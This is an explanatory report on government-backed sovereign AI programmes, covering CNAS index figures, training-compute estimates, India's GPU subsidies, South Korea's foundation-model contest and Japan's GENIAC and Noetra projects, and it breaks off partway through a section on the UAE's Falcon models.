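# National sovereign AI programmes: aims, budgets and results

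## What sovereign AI programmes are and why governments pay for them

A sovereign AI programme is a government-backed effort to build computing power, AI models or datasets at home, for stated national reasons. Such programmes have multiplied since 2023, and by mid-2026 one country in three had at least one, according to *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026) from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that keeps a public index of them.

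The programmes respond to a market dominated by the United States and China. About 90 percent of the computing power for the most advanced AI is in those two countries, and their companies have made nearly all of the top-ranked models. A ministry, hospital or army elsewhere that wants such a model usually has to rent it from a foreign company, which is subject to its own government's laws.

Samira Gazzane writes in the World Economic Forum's *What does it take to build a competitive sovereign AI ecosystem?* (2026) that there is no global consensus on how much independence the word "sovereign" requires. Companies also advertise ordinary business products under the same label. CNAS's index overview, *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, uses a fairly strict working definition, which requires the state to put real resources into domestic computing power, models or data and to tie the project openly to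 a strategic interest.

### Compute, models and data

Compute is the processing power used to train and run AI models. Most of it comes from GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once. The American company Nvidia designs most of the GPUs in use. A government can build its own data centre, or pay a private operator for GPU-hours and hand them out to universities and start-ups. Data projects collect text, speech and other training material, such as a large body of writing in a national language.

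The models in these programmes are mostly foundation models, large general-purpose models that users can adapt to many tasks. Each has billions of parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. A language model trains by repeatedly predicting the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a text. A program then adjusts the parameters to make the model's predictions slightly better.

A country that wants a national model can train one from scratch, starting with random parameters and training on trillions of tokens. Its developers can then choose the training text and set the model's licence. Alternatively, they can fine-tune an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run on their own machines. Fine-tuning means training the model further on new material, such as sample questions and answers in the national language, sometimes after a long run of training on raw national text.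 This costs a fraction as much, but the resulting model usually carries the base model's licence and the effects of its original training data.

Most governments with a model project fine-tune an existing model. CNAS finds that 14 of the 25 projects that disclose a base model use Llama, from the American company Meta, followed by models from France's Mistral, Google and China's Alibaba. The supply of open models may shrink. Chavez (2026), in *Open Weights and Sovereign AI*, notes that Meta's AI chief has called the company's newer Muse Spark model unsuitable for open release in its current form, and that Alibaba has also hinted at a more closed approach. Governments can keep using models they have already downloaded, but these will become outdated, and if the big companies stop releasing open models, governments will have to get replacements elsewhere.

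### Measuring a model by its training compute

Developers describe their models in ways that make comparison hard, so it helps to have one number. Training compute, the count of arithmetic operations that went into training, is the usual choice. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, which documents the model database of a non-profit research institute, gives the common shortcut:

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

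The six is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Making a prediction takes two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to correct the parameters afterwards takes about four more. If the developers run through the same text more than once, every pass counts. The word "active" matters because many recent models have a mixture-of-experts design, which divides the network into many parts and sends each token through only a few of them. A model with 500 billion parameters may use 30 billion for any one token, and only those 30 billion belong in the formula. A model's headline size can therefore greatly overstate the computation it needs.

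Training a model with 10 billion active parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³, or 6 × 10²³, operations. A thousand Nvidia H100 chips, each running at 40 percent of its peak of roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, would finish in about 17 days, at a cost many governments can afford.

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable in the world at a given time, takes far more computation. The largest training run known to Epoch AI was for Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations. That is more than 800 times the example above, and would take the same thousand chips some 40 years. Newer models have probably used more, but their makers rarely publish the figures, so the Grok 4 figure is best read as a minimum. The researcher Ryan Greenblatt, quoted in *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, guessed that Claude Mythos, a 2026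 model from the American company Anthropic, took around 10²⁷ operations, based on the company's overall supply of chips.

All such compute figures are rough. Epoch AI's *AI Models* database labels its records as accurate to within a factor of 3, 10 or 30, so a twofold gap between two national models may just be estimation error, but a gap of several hundredfold between a national model and the frontier is real. Compute also measures effort, and quality only indirectly, because good data and clever methods produce a better model with the same number of operations.

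### How many programmes there are, and who pays

The methodology paper for CNAS's *Sovereign AI Index* (2026) requires each project to have a document, such as a law, a contract or a published strategy, and an actual public contribution, which may be money, land, tax credits or computing time. A press release about a "strategic partnership" does not qualify. The contribution must be at least $2 million for infrastructure or $250,000 for a model or dataset; where governments publish no budget, CNAS judges by the size of the hardware or the model. New computing centres must be in the country or its region. CNAS excludes the United States and China, projects from before December 2022 that have had no new AI investment since, and contracts that only buy off-the-shelf AI services.

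CNAS set the thresholds low to avoid confusing a country's wealth with its ambition. As a result, a small language model and a multi-billion-dollar data centre each count as one project.

The August 2026 edition, with data to June, lists 185 projects (the accompanying commentary gives 184) in 67 countries and the European Union, up from one project in January 2023. Infrastructure accounts for 59 percent of the projects, models for 32 percent and data for 9 percent. Infrastructure's share is growing, and it made up 80 percent of the projects that governments launched in the first half of 2026. Four in ten of the countries back only one project. Only a handful of places, including India, South Korea, the United Kingdom and Taiwan, have programmes that cover infrastructure, models and data.

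Investment is far more concentrated in a few countries than projects are. Ten countries account for roughly 90 percent of the investment that CNAS could find, and the United Arab Emirates and Japan alone account for nearly two-thirds. Outside the top ten, a country's total rarely exceeds a few hundred million dollars.

CNAS calculates these totals by adding up whatever governments and companies disclose. It concedes in its notes that the sources do not consistently distinguish between roadmaps, signed contracts, approved budgets and money already spent. A country that has only announced a large plan can therefore rank above one with a working supercomputer, so the ranking is better evidence of what governments have promised than of what they have built. Interpreting any single figure requires knowing whether the state has announced, committed or spent the money.

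The index is more reliable on foreign dependence because it counts projects rather than dollars. More than three-fifths of the infrastructure and model projects have at least one disclosed foreign partner, and four-fifths of those involve an American company, or about half of all projects. Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45 percent of the infrastructure projects. The share of projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31 to 37 percent between the April and August editions, though some of these may have undisclosed partners. CNAS concludes that building a national data centre to escape American cloud companies only shifts the dependence from the cloud to the chips.

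The share of models trained from scratch is less certain. The CNAS commentary puts it at about 40 percent of model projects, a new high, but the index itself lists 21 such projects out of roughly 63, or a third. By either count, the number of projects training models from scratch has more than doubled since the end of 2024.

### Four motives

Governments give four kinds of reason for these programmes, and most programmes mix them. For security, they want to keep sensitive data inside the country and give their armed forces and intelligence services capable tools. For the economy, they hope to keep investment, jobs and productivity gains at home. They also often cite language and culture, since developers train the leading models largely on English text, and a country with a smaller language may want a model that handles its idiom and norms properly. Finally, they fear being cut off from foreign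 AI technology.

Different motives call for different purchases, but public statements tend to blur the distinctions. A ministry worried about confidential files can run somebody else's open-weight model on its own machines. A country worried about its language may get more from a good dataset than from a data centre. Only a country that fears losing access to foreign technology altogether has a reason to do everything at home, and until 2026 that fear was easy to dismiss as hypothetical.

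That changed in June. On the 2nd, President Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary scheme in which developers would show the government powerful new models up to 30 days before release. Ten days later, the government sent Anthropic an export control directive barring all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States, from accessing two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Fable 5 had been widely released that same week. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order covered the company's own foreign employees, and the only way to comply was to switch both models off for everybody. Anthropic believed the government was concerned about a method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in hacking. It called the method narrow and disagreed with the order. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models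 offline* (2026) described the controls as Washington's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

Two White House offices then asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to hold back its next model, GPT-5.6. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first such request before a launch. OpenAI agreed to start with customers whose names it had shared with the government. DeepLearning.AI's *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* counted around 20 of these organisations, and AFP's *OpenAI restricts limited release of new model to US only* (2026) reported that the initial release was limited to the United States.

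Both episodes ended quickly and were an inconvenience more than a crisis for foreign customers, who lost the newest tools for less than three weeks. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on Anthropic's models on 30 June, and the company said it would begin restoring access the next day (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The White House cleared GPT-5.6 in early July, and OpenAI set the general release for 9 July (Holmberg, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*, 2026). Anthropic's older models stayed online throughout.

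The way it happened probably worried foreign governments more. The directive made no exception for citizens of allied countries and arrived late on a Friday with no details of the security concern. *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026) cites critics who see an improvised licensing system with no published criteria and no appeal. Nearly all sovereign AI programmes began before June 2026, so that month's events cannot explain why they were created. But the events did show that the American government was able and willing to do what the programmes were partly meant to guard against.

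### Is a weaker national model worth having?

An obvious objection to national models is that they cost a lot and are worse than models anyone can rent. CNAS, which is sympathetic to the programmes, says that every model in its index trained from scratch lags far behind the frontier. About two-thirds of them have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of frontier language models is growing fivefold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. A programme with a flat budget therefore falls further behind every year, and officials and companies that are free to choose will probably keep using foreign products. Gazzane concludes that most countries do better to pick the layers where they have some advantage and manage their dependence on partners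 for the rest.

Defenders of national models mostly accept that they will trail the frontier, but argue that many jobs do not need the best model. Translating a confidential court file does not get harder when a better model is released, so a model that is good enough this year will still be good enough next year, and cheaper to run. CNAS points to the Swiss canton of Ticino, which adapted a national model to translate confidential documents. For work that must stay in-house, a national model should be compared with other models that can run there, which excludes the best rented model.

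The other defence of these programmes is that they provide insurance. A country with its own model, its own machines and people who can train the next version has a fallback if a foreign supplier withdraws, and it may get better terms from that supplier in the meantime. For this to work, the fallback has to be good enough to take over real work, and the chips have to be in the country already, because new ones from Nvidia fall under the same American export control system that stopped Fable 5. A cheaper form of insurance is to keep a copy of the best foreign open-weight model on a domestic computer. Training from scratch is worth the extra cost only if foreign developers stop releasing such models, or if the government wants the skill of building them for its own sake.

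## India and South Korea: state support for competing model developers

India and South Korea both decided that training models from scratch was worth the money. They left the work to private developers and supported them mainly with computing time. India backs 20 projects at the same time, while South Korea set up a knockout contest. In the autumn of 2026, South Korea announced a far larger additional project because the contest looked too small to reach its target.

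### How India subsidises computing time

India's cabinet approved the IndiaAI Mission in March 2024 with ₹10,372 crore (roughly $1.25 billion; a crore is ten million) for five years. Business Standard's *Govt likely to push for use of domestic AI models in critical sectors* (2026) lists the mission's seven parts as computing capacity, an innovation centre, a datasets platform, application development, skills, start-up finance and "Safe & Trusted AI". According to Sahdev's *Why India's AI mission is funding the wrong half* (2026), the mission used only around ₹800 crore of the previous year's ₹2,000 crore budget, and its next allocation was only about ₹1,000 crore.

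Most of the computing time comes from private data centres. Companies bid to supply GPUs at an hourly price, and the government puts the winners on a list of approved suppliers. Start-ups, researchers and public bodies then apply for GPU-hours, and the state pays part of the bill. Business Standard's *Successful GPU bidders likely to offer compute capacity to global firms* (2026) puts the average lowest bid after three rounds at nearly ₹115 per GPU-hour, and about ₹140 for an Nvidia H100. The state covers up to 40 percent of the cost for selected companies. The full 40 percent would bring the average down to about ₹69, close to the ₹65 that Sahdev gives as the price users pay.

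Sarvam, the start-up with the best-known Indian models, issued debentures to the government in return for subsidised GPUs, according to Free Press Journal's *Centre May Take 1-2% Stake In AI Startup Sarvam Under IndiaAI Mission* (2026). The debentures should convert into a stake of 1 to 2 percent.

The scheme depends on foreign hardware. The first ten suppliers offered 18,693 GPUs, more than three-quarters of them Nvidia H100s or H200s. Later rounds took the total above 38,000, by Sahdev's count. Supply may now exceed demand. A senior official told Business Standard in October 2026 that there was "not enough uptake of GPUs in India right now", so the government is likely to encourage suppliers to sell spare capacity abroad at commercial rates. In the latest round, for 10,000 more GPUs, the government will buy five years of computing time from the winning suppliers and pass it on to users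 as applications arrive, so the state will bear the cost of any unused time.

### What 9.3 million GPU-hours amount to

Ministers gave the lower house of parliament the same figure twice, in July and August 2026: 93.18 lakh GPU-hours sanctioned for 237 projects. A lakh is 100,000, so that is 9.318 million hours. Both ANI's *IndiaAI Mission* (2026) and ANI's *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* (2026) report it. Running day and night, 38,000 GPUs could supply

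38,000 × 8,760 ≈ 333 million GPU-hours a year.

The sanctioned hours are 2.8 percent of that, or about ten days' work for the whole pool.

These figures do not establish that 97 percent of the chips are idle. The count of 38,000 GPUs comes from Sahdev's column and appears in neither of ANI's reports on the replies. It covers chips that suppliers have brought into the scheme but can also rent to other customers. The sanctioned hours have accumulated since the scheme began, and some may not have been used.

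The subsidy figures raise a bigger doubt about the number of GPU-hours reported to parliament. *India Wants AI Champions, Where is Its AI Industry?* (Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan, 2026) cites an analysis by the news site ThePrint that found ₹12.75 billion in computing subsidies committed by 8 October. If the state pays about ₹50 of the ₹115 price of each GPU-hour, that money would cover about 255 million hours. Even if the state paid the full price, it would cover 111 million, twelve times the number reported to parliament. New approvals after August can hardly explain a gap that large. The parliamentary figure probably leaves out most of the time that went to the model developers, who received 83 percent of the subsidy. The official's admission about weak uptake is better evidence of slack demand than the 2.8 percent figure.

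### What India's developers have released

The 20 selected proposals are for 12 large models and eight small ones, and the developers keep the intellectual property. Sarvam has released models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters under an open-source licence. BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, has released several multilingual models. Gnani has launched a speech-to-speech model, Avataar has launched a video generator, and Soket and ZenteiQ have launched smaller foundation models. Several other developers expect to need another 12 to 15 months.

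The quality of the models is hard to judge. An official told Business Standard in November that some had reached up to 80 percent of the capacity of leading frontier models, but the article cites no test. Without one, the figure means little, because a model can score close to the leader on an easy test and still fail a hard one.

More evidence is available about use, at least for Sarvam. *Sarvam has India's AI edge, but can it survive Big Tech's shadow?* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) reports company figures of more than two million conversations a day and 500,000 hours of transcribed audio a month. Sarvam's technology runs voice services in ten languages for Aadhaar, the national identity system. The insurer SBI Life is deploying Sarvam's conversational agents across 80 million customers.

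Sarvam is still a very small business, with revenue of ₹45 crore in the last financial year, although that was a thirtyfold rise. In the April-to-June quarter, Indian consumers spent about ₹62 crore on Anthropic's Claude app and ₹113 crore on ChatGPT, which had 330 million monthly users in India by May. The comparison is a little unfair because Sarvam sells mostly to institutions, where a contract for ten Indian languages may matter more than an app's ranking. But the figures suggest that few Indians who choose an AI product for themselves choose an Indian one.

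Sarvam intends its next model to have more than a trillion parameters. The company has access to about 2,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips and wants 10,000. Nvidia has invested $75 million in the company.

### Chips against data, and the Chinese models

Sahdev argues that the mission spends too much on computing, which takes over 40 percent of its budget according to an analysis he cites from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre. In his view, computing gets cheaper every year without India's help, while data in Indian languages gets scarcer as machine-written text fills the web and elderly speakers of small languages die. Tighter privacy law also makes new data more expensive to collect. He would spend any additional money on recording speech and scanning archives.

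He concedes that the mission runs a datasets platform, AIKosh, and that a start-up cannot begin if it cannot afford a GPU. Recording and scanning also cost far less than chips, so a 40 percent share for computing does not by itself show neglect of data. Cheaper chips in 2030 will not help a team that needs to train a model now. His argument is strongest on timing, because India can postpone buying GPUs without permanent loss, which is not true of making recordings.

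Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan object to how the chips are allocated. According to ThePrint, foundation-model builders received ₹10.58 billion of the subsidy through 16 approvals, while researchers, students and fellows together received 0.8 percent. Training a large model takes far more computation than a doctoral project, so an uneven split is unsurprising, but it is harder to defend giving some researchers only ₹18.

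The dispute over Sarvam began when the company announced that it would also host and sell access to other developers' open-weight models, several of them Chinese. Critics asked why a company with preferential access to GPUs was building a business on foreign models. Sridharan and Venkatanarayanan call the question legitimate, but think it matters less than the policies that shaped Sarvam's choice. They argue that India has concentrated on a few champions, when an AI industry also needs firms that host, secure and build on models.

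Hosting a Chinese model on Indian machines serves the mission quite well if the aim is to keep data in the country, because a bank's documents never leave India. If the aim is to learn to build models, hosting contributes only revenue, and the main sign of progress will be whether Sarvam finishes its trillion-parameter model.

The government may soon do more to create demand for Indian models. Officials told Business Standard in November that it was likely to promote them in state-run critical sectors such as defence and aerospace, and that it could ask critical departments to avoid foreign frontier models completely. It has already asked some sectors, including defence, to review how they could use the mission's models, but it has not yet issued an order. A rule against foreign models would protect those departments from a cut-off like the one in June 2026 and guarantee Indian developers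 some customers. It would also bar the armed forces from the best tools available, based on an 80 percent figure that outsiders cannot check.

### South Korea's contest and its originality rule

South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT launched a contest in June 2025 to develop foundation models with at least 95 percent of the performance of the world's leading models. Five teams started: LG AI Research, the mobile operator SK Telecom, the start-up Upstage, the internet company Naver's cloud arm, and NC AI, from a games group. The state would supply GPUs and data, and drop teams at each stage until two remained.

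The contest required teams to train their models from scratch, so a fine-tuned foreign model did not qualify. In January 2026 the ministry disqualified Naver, whose model interpreted images using an already trained vision encoder from Alibaba's Qwen. A vision encoder turns a picture into numbers that a language model can process. Naver argued that the encoder was a standard part and that it had built the language model, the core of the system, itself. The ministry was right on a strict definition of training from scratch, but its decision removed one of the country's most experienced developers over a part that does none of the model's reasoning.

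NC AI was eliminated in the same round because of its overall score. The ministry changed its rules to admit another team to fill the vacancy, and the start-up Motif Technologies won the place. Lee (2026) reports in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* that the rule change also drew criticism.

SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, gives an idea of the scale. It has 519 billion parameters, but only 33 billion are active for each token, and it trained on about 10 trillion tokens. By the training-compute formula, that makes

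6 × 3.3 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹³ ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations.

xAI's Grok 4 took about 250 times as many.

### The dispute over Motif

In August 2026 the ministry scored the four remaining teams out of 100, with 40 points for benchmarks, 35 for expert assessment and 25 for users. Motif came last and was eliminated. Lee (2026), in *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*, reports that Motif's model, Motif 3, had just scored 47 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used composite of AI tests. This put it tenth in the world and first outside the United States and China. On the same index, Upstage scored 37, SK Telecom 35 and LG 31.

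The index accounted for only 25 of the 40 benchmark points, and a Korean agency's own tests for the other 15, according to 안 (2026), in *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침"*. Motif complained that its 16-point lead over LG had shrunk to about four, which is what happens if each score on the 100-point index is divided by four to fit the 25 points available. The gap between best and worst was 2.4 points in the expert assessment and five in the user assessment, so a team could lose its whole benchmark lead in those two assessments.

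| Part of the score | Maximum | Average of four teams | Gap between first and last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks | 40 | 22.5 | 4.0 |
| Experts | 35 | 28.8 | 2.4 |
| Users | 25 | 17.6 | 5.0 |

Motif filed an objection asking for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons, and an answer on whether users had known whose model they were testing. It said it did not want its place back. The ministry replied that it had agreed the criteria with the companies in advance and that the project was meant to produce models people would use. It had also asked Artificial Analysis whether any team had tuned its model to the test, and the firm found no evidence of systematic memorisation. The ministry dismissed the objection on 11 September.

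Motif's complaint about the formula is weak, since the weights were public, but its complaint about secrecy is better. The ministry published only averages and gaps, to spare the companies embarrassment, so outsiders cannot tell whether usability was a real weakness or a matter of brand recognition.

Experts interviewed by 서 (2026) for *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언* mostly wanted usability defined in measurable terms, such as response time and running cost. Lee Seung-hyun of Gachon University suggested limiting outside indices to 20 or 30 percent of the total, arguing that the national budget would otherwise be spent on improving rankings on a foreign leaderboard. The August weighting of 25 percent was already within that range.

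### Why the 95 percent target came into doubt

The target was set as a share of a figure that kept changing. Vice Minister Ryu Je-myung told reporters in October that the ministry began to reconsider after Anthropic previewed Claude Mythos in April 2026. By mid-June, companies and experts had told the ministry that competition had reached a different level and that the contest was too small a response, as 이 (2026) reports in *독파모 끝까지 간다…"프론티어 AI 사업 별도 추진"*. In *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*, Nam (2026) quotes Han Dong-hoon, an independent opposition lawmaker, who said "What was lacking was our strategy" and pointed out that American and Chinese AI had been advancing in 2025 too.

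A rough calculation supports the companies' view. In the current stage, each of the three remaining teams gets about 1,000 Nvidia B200 GPUs for six months, worth around 40 billion won ($30 million). At 40 percent of their peak speed, those chips could perform about 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations. That is seven times the training compute of A.X K1 but about one thirty-fifth of the compute used for Grok 4, a 2025 model. The teams can add their own chips, and better methods can make up part of the difference, as Motif's result suggests. Even so, they are very unlikely to reach 95 percent of the newest models' performance this way.

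### The frontier programme

The ministry has responded with a separate programme, due to start in March 2027. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) describes a plan for 4.7 trillion won ($3.5 billion) of public investment, with 3.9 trillion for 10,000 of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin GPUs and 0.8 trillion for training data. The state would buy equity instead of giving grants, so that taxpayers share in any profit, and private investors would have to match the state's investment.

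South Korea's parliament passed the 2027 budget on 2 December. It includes 4.6 trillion won for GPUs, data and skilled staff to begin work on a top-level Korean model, according to 박 (2026), in *과기정통부 내년 예산 29.7조 확정...AI에 9.4조 투입*, so the plan seems to have kept nearly all its proposed funding. The public money has not yet been spent, and the private money the government hopes for has not been secured. At an October hearing reported by 서 (2026), in *배경훈 "프론티어 AI, 대통령 지시 아냐…SPC 설립도 미확정"*, the opposition lawmaker Park Jeong-ha put the private funding at 11 trillion won and worried that the government would pressure companies to pay.

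The ministry first considered giving the job to the contest's two winners. Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told the hearing that raising each company's allocation from 1,000 GPUs to 10,000 or more would have looked like favouritism, so the ministry chose an open call. It has not decided who will lead the work or whether to create a special company for it.

Even this would not reach the frontier. If a Vera Rubin chip does twice the work of a B200, 10,000 of them could perform nearly 6 × 10²⁶ operations in a year. That is slightly more than it took to train Grok 4, but the leaders' training compute keeps growing. 안 (2026) reports in *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"* that Ryu calls parity with the American companies unrealistic and aims for something close to China's best open models. More than four-fifths of the planned public money would also go on chips from a single American designer,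 so South Korea would have its own model but still depend on American export policy for the machines to train the next one.

### One track or two

The contest will continue alongside the new programme. The ministry expects to pick its two finalists in February 2027 and has promised each of them 1,000 GPUs for the rest of that year. Bae argues that the two projects serve different purposes, because a factory may need a cheap, fast and secure model more than a brilliant one, while the frontier model is for problems such as cyberattacks. Stopping the contest now would also punish companies that had committed staff and money relying on the government's promises.

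Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, reports two professors' doubts about the two-track strategy. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer the frontier model once it exists, which would leave the contest's winners without a purpose. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University notes that the contest was itself supposed to produce a frontier model, and wants the ministry to define "frontier" and avoid paying for the same datasets twice.

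Lee's objection assumes that the frontier programme will succeed, which is not guaranteed. Until it does, South Korea has the contest's models, and keeping the contest costs little by comparison. GPU support for all three teams in this stage comes to about 120 billion won, less than 3 percent of the new programme's public budget. A stronger reason than money to merge the two is that the country has a limited number of engineers who can train a large model.

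Both tracks also need users. Bae wrote in September that many Korean workplaces still run Chinese open-weight models, and that the contest should next aim to produce models people choose, according to 서 (2026) in *배경훈 부총리 "독파모 계속된다…프론티어 AI에도 도전"*. Ko Byoung-chul of Keimyung University wants the state to become Korean developers' first customer and to stop building public chatbots of its own, as quoted by 김 (2026) in *AI에 9.4조원 쏟는 정부…업계 "국산 AI 구매·활용도 중요"*. The ministry has made a start on this with a chatbot service for the general public, which consortia led by Kakao, SK Telecom and KT will run on Korean models. The September budget proposal set aside 250 billion won for the service, enough for an estimated ten million users a day, as 서 (2026) reports in *과기정통부 내년 AI에 9.4조 투입…'베라루빈' 1만장 확보에 3.85조*.

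## Japan, the UAE and Saudi Arabia: the largest investments

Japan and the United Arab Emirates account for most of the investment in CNAS's index, and Saudi Arabia's data-centre plans are on the same scale as the UAE's. Much of that money is for chips and buildings that are not yet in use. Japan's main computing centre should open in 2028. The Gulf states' centres depend on American export licences, and since February 2026 a war has also put them within range of attack.

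### Japan's first subsidies

Japan began by subsidising its cloud companies. In April 2024 the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) approved up to ¥72.5 billion, then about $470 million, for five projects to install computing equipment for AI developers. METI explained in *Approval of Plans for Ensuring a Stable Supply of Cloud Programs* (2024) that companies based in Japan had only about 30 percent of the domestic market for basic cloud services, and that an interruption in the supply of generative AI could seriously harm the country.

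Sakura Internet, a hosting company, could receive up to ¥50.1 billion, more than two-thirds of the total. It had already won a grant of up to ¥6.8 billion in June 2023, according to Global Trade Alert's *Japan* (2023). The state covers a third to a half of each company's costs, according to The Asia Business Daily's *One-Third Support for AI Supercomputer Development Costs*, so the companies had to provide at least as much themselves. All these sums are maximums, and the companies may have received less.

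Model developers have a separate programme, the Generative AI Accelerator Challenge (GENIAC), which METI and the state research funder NEDO have run since February 2024. Companies propose a model, and the winners get help finding GPUs and a subsidy towards the cost of using them for six to eight months. The first cycle had ten developers and the second had 19, according to the programme's event reports, GENIAC (2024) and GENIAC (2025). METI's *Selection of 16 New Projects to support the development of AI Models* (2026) lists 16 projects for the fourth cycle. GENIAC holds a new call for each cycle, whereas South Korea's contest removes teams at every stage. Some of the computing came from hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, most of which are American, so Japan was probably subsidising the use of foreign clouds that it wanted to rely on less.

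The results are modest, and most of the evidence comes from the developers. At the start of GENIAC's third cycle, one company told participants that its previous model had beaten OpenAI's GPT-4o at understanding business documents. That comparison covers only one kind of task and uses a model from May 2024. Preferred Networks, a Tokyo start-up, used its PLaMo language model as the starting point for a small model that interprets images for autonomous machines.

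The government has since arranged a better test on GENAI, its internal AI platform, which opened to about 100,000 officials in May 2026 and should eventually reach 180,000. The Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models* describes a plan to run three Japanese models on Sakura's cloud: NTT Data's tsuzumi 2, Fujitsu's Takane 32B and PLaMo 2.0 Prime. In tests scheduled for September to November, officials would compare answers from different models without knowing their source and choose the better one. The tests also include Anthropic's Claude and Amazon's Nova, as eWeek's *Japan Tests Domestic LLMs Against Claude and Amazon Nova* reports, and the results will help the agency decide what to buy from fiscal 2027. Japan defines a domestic model more loosely than South Korea does, since Fujitsu developed Takane with the Canadian company Cohere.

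### Noetra and the move to robots

In May 2026 METI began to put GENIAC money into industry and robotics. METI's *Selection of Nine R&D Themes* (2026) lists nine projects to prepare manufacturing and other data for AI training, along with two to build models that steer vehicles, drones or ships. On 30 June the ministry chose a new company, Noetra, and a national research institute, AIST, for FRONTia, a far larger project to build a multimodal foundation model for robots and factories. A multimodal model works with images, video and sound as well as text.

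Japan has committed ¥387.3 billion (about $2.4 billion) for the first year of its AI programme. The state could spend up to ¥1 trillion ($6.2 billion) over five years, but later payments depend on progress (Chen, 2026, *Japan launches US$6.2 billion AI initiative*).

Noetra has 44 investors, with SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda at the core, and borrows many of its engineers from them, AIST and Preferred Networks. Honda's *Noetra Launches Full-Scale R&D for Japan-Developed Multimodal Foundation Model* sets out three stages. Work on a reasoning model with strong Japanese begins in fiscal 2026, which ends in March 2027. By fiscal 2028 Noetra wants a model that handles text, images, video and audio together, and by fiscal 2030 one that understands space and physical properties well enough to work in the real world. According to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to provide aid for domestic AI development project*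 (2026), the first release could come before April 2027, with an improved version every year after.

Japan chose this field partly because it is behind in the others. GENIAC (2026) reports that Yutaka Matsuo, who chairs the government's expert committee on AI strategy, acknowledged at the FRONTia launch that the country still struggles to compete with the most advanced models. Developers trained those models largely on public web text, where Japan has no advantage. But Japan has many records from factories, care homes and disaster sites, most of which are not on the web. The industry minister, Ryosei Akazawa, argues that an ageing population, frequent disasters and the dismantling of the Fukushima nuclear plant all produce data that other countries lack.

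Robots could also relieve Japan's labour shortage. METI's *Press Conference by Minister Akazawa (Excerpt)* (2026) gives a target of about 10 million robots by 2040, and the government wants more than 30 percent of the world market for AI robotics by then. Hironobu Tamba, who left SoftBank's language-model work to become Noetra's chief executive, calls the company a "last chance" for Japan (Stan, 2026, *Noetra’s CEO calls his robot AI startup a ‘last chance’ for Japan*).

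Limited computing power is another reason to avoid a race with the American chatbots. Noetra plans a 140-megawatt centre with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs. On the assumptions used above for South Korea's Vera Rubin chips, these could perform about 1.6 × 10²⁷ operations in a year, more than Greenblatt's guess for Claude Mythos. But construction starts in April 2027 and the centre opens in June 2028. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, training a leading model will by then take about 3 × 10²⁸ operations, which the centre would need about 20 years to perform.

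For now, Noetra has staff and a plan, and it rents computing time on other Japanese companies' machines. The Next Web's *Japan is building a 140MW AI factory for robots* notes that nobody has said what the new centre will cost. The first-year subsidy is for a fiscal year that ends just before construction begins, so it is unclear how much of it will pay for chips. The market research firm IDC expects most of it to go on infrastructure.

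### Will 44 companies share their data?

IDC's *Japan’s National AI Infrastructure* (Shinya Kato, 2026) describes Japan as leaving the computing hardware to Nvidia while trying to keep ownership of the data and the models. Some critics dismiss the project as dependence on a single supplier, because Nvidia provides the chips, the networking and the design of the centre, but Kato finds that too simple. The people in charge have also built language models from scratch before.

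Kato worries more about the data. Noetra is asking competing companies to pool factory records that each regards as confidential and a source of advantage. Companies that contribute may then demand a model tuned to their own products, and the result could be "optimal for no one".

Nvidia's open models for robots make this problem worse. In the same week as Noetra's announcement, the robot makers Fanuc, Yaskawa and Kawasaki Heavy Industries, all participants in Noetra, committed to building on them. The companies will have a usable alternative years before Noetra's real-world model is due, which gives them less reason to share their best data. When a reporter asked Minister Akazawa whether a model developed only in Japan would be less competitive, he pointed to AIST's planned work with institutes in the United States, Canada, France and Britain. Foreign researchers may improve the model, but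 they cannot persuade Japanese companies to share trade secrets.

### The UAE's Falcon and K2 models

Two public institutions in Abu Dhabi train models. The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a government research centre, makes the Falcon series. Its largest model, Falcon 180B, came out in 2023 after training on 3.5 trillion tokens:

6 × 1.8 × 10¹¹ × 3.5 × 10¹² ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁴ operations.

That is nearly twice the figure for SK Telecom's A.X K1, a much later model, although TII trained Falcon 180B on Amazon's cloud.

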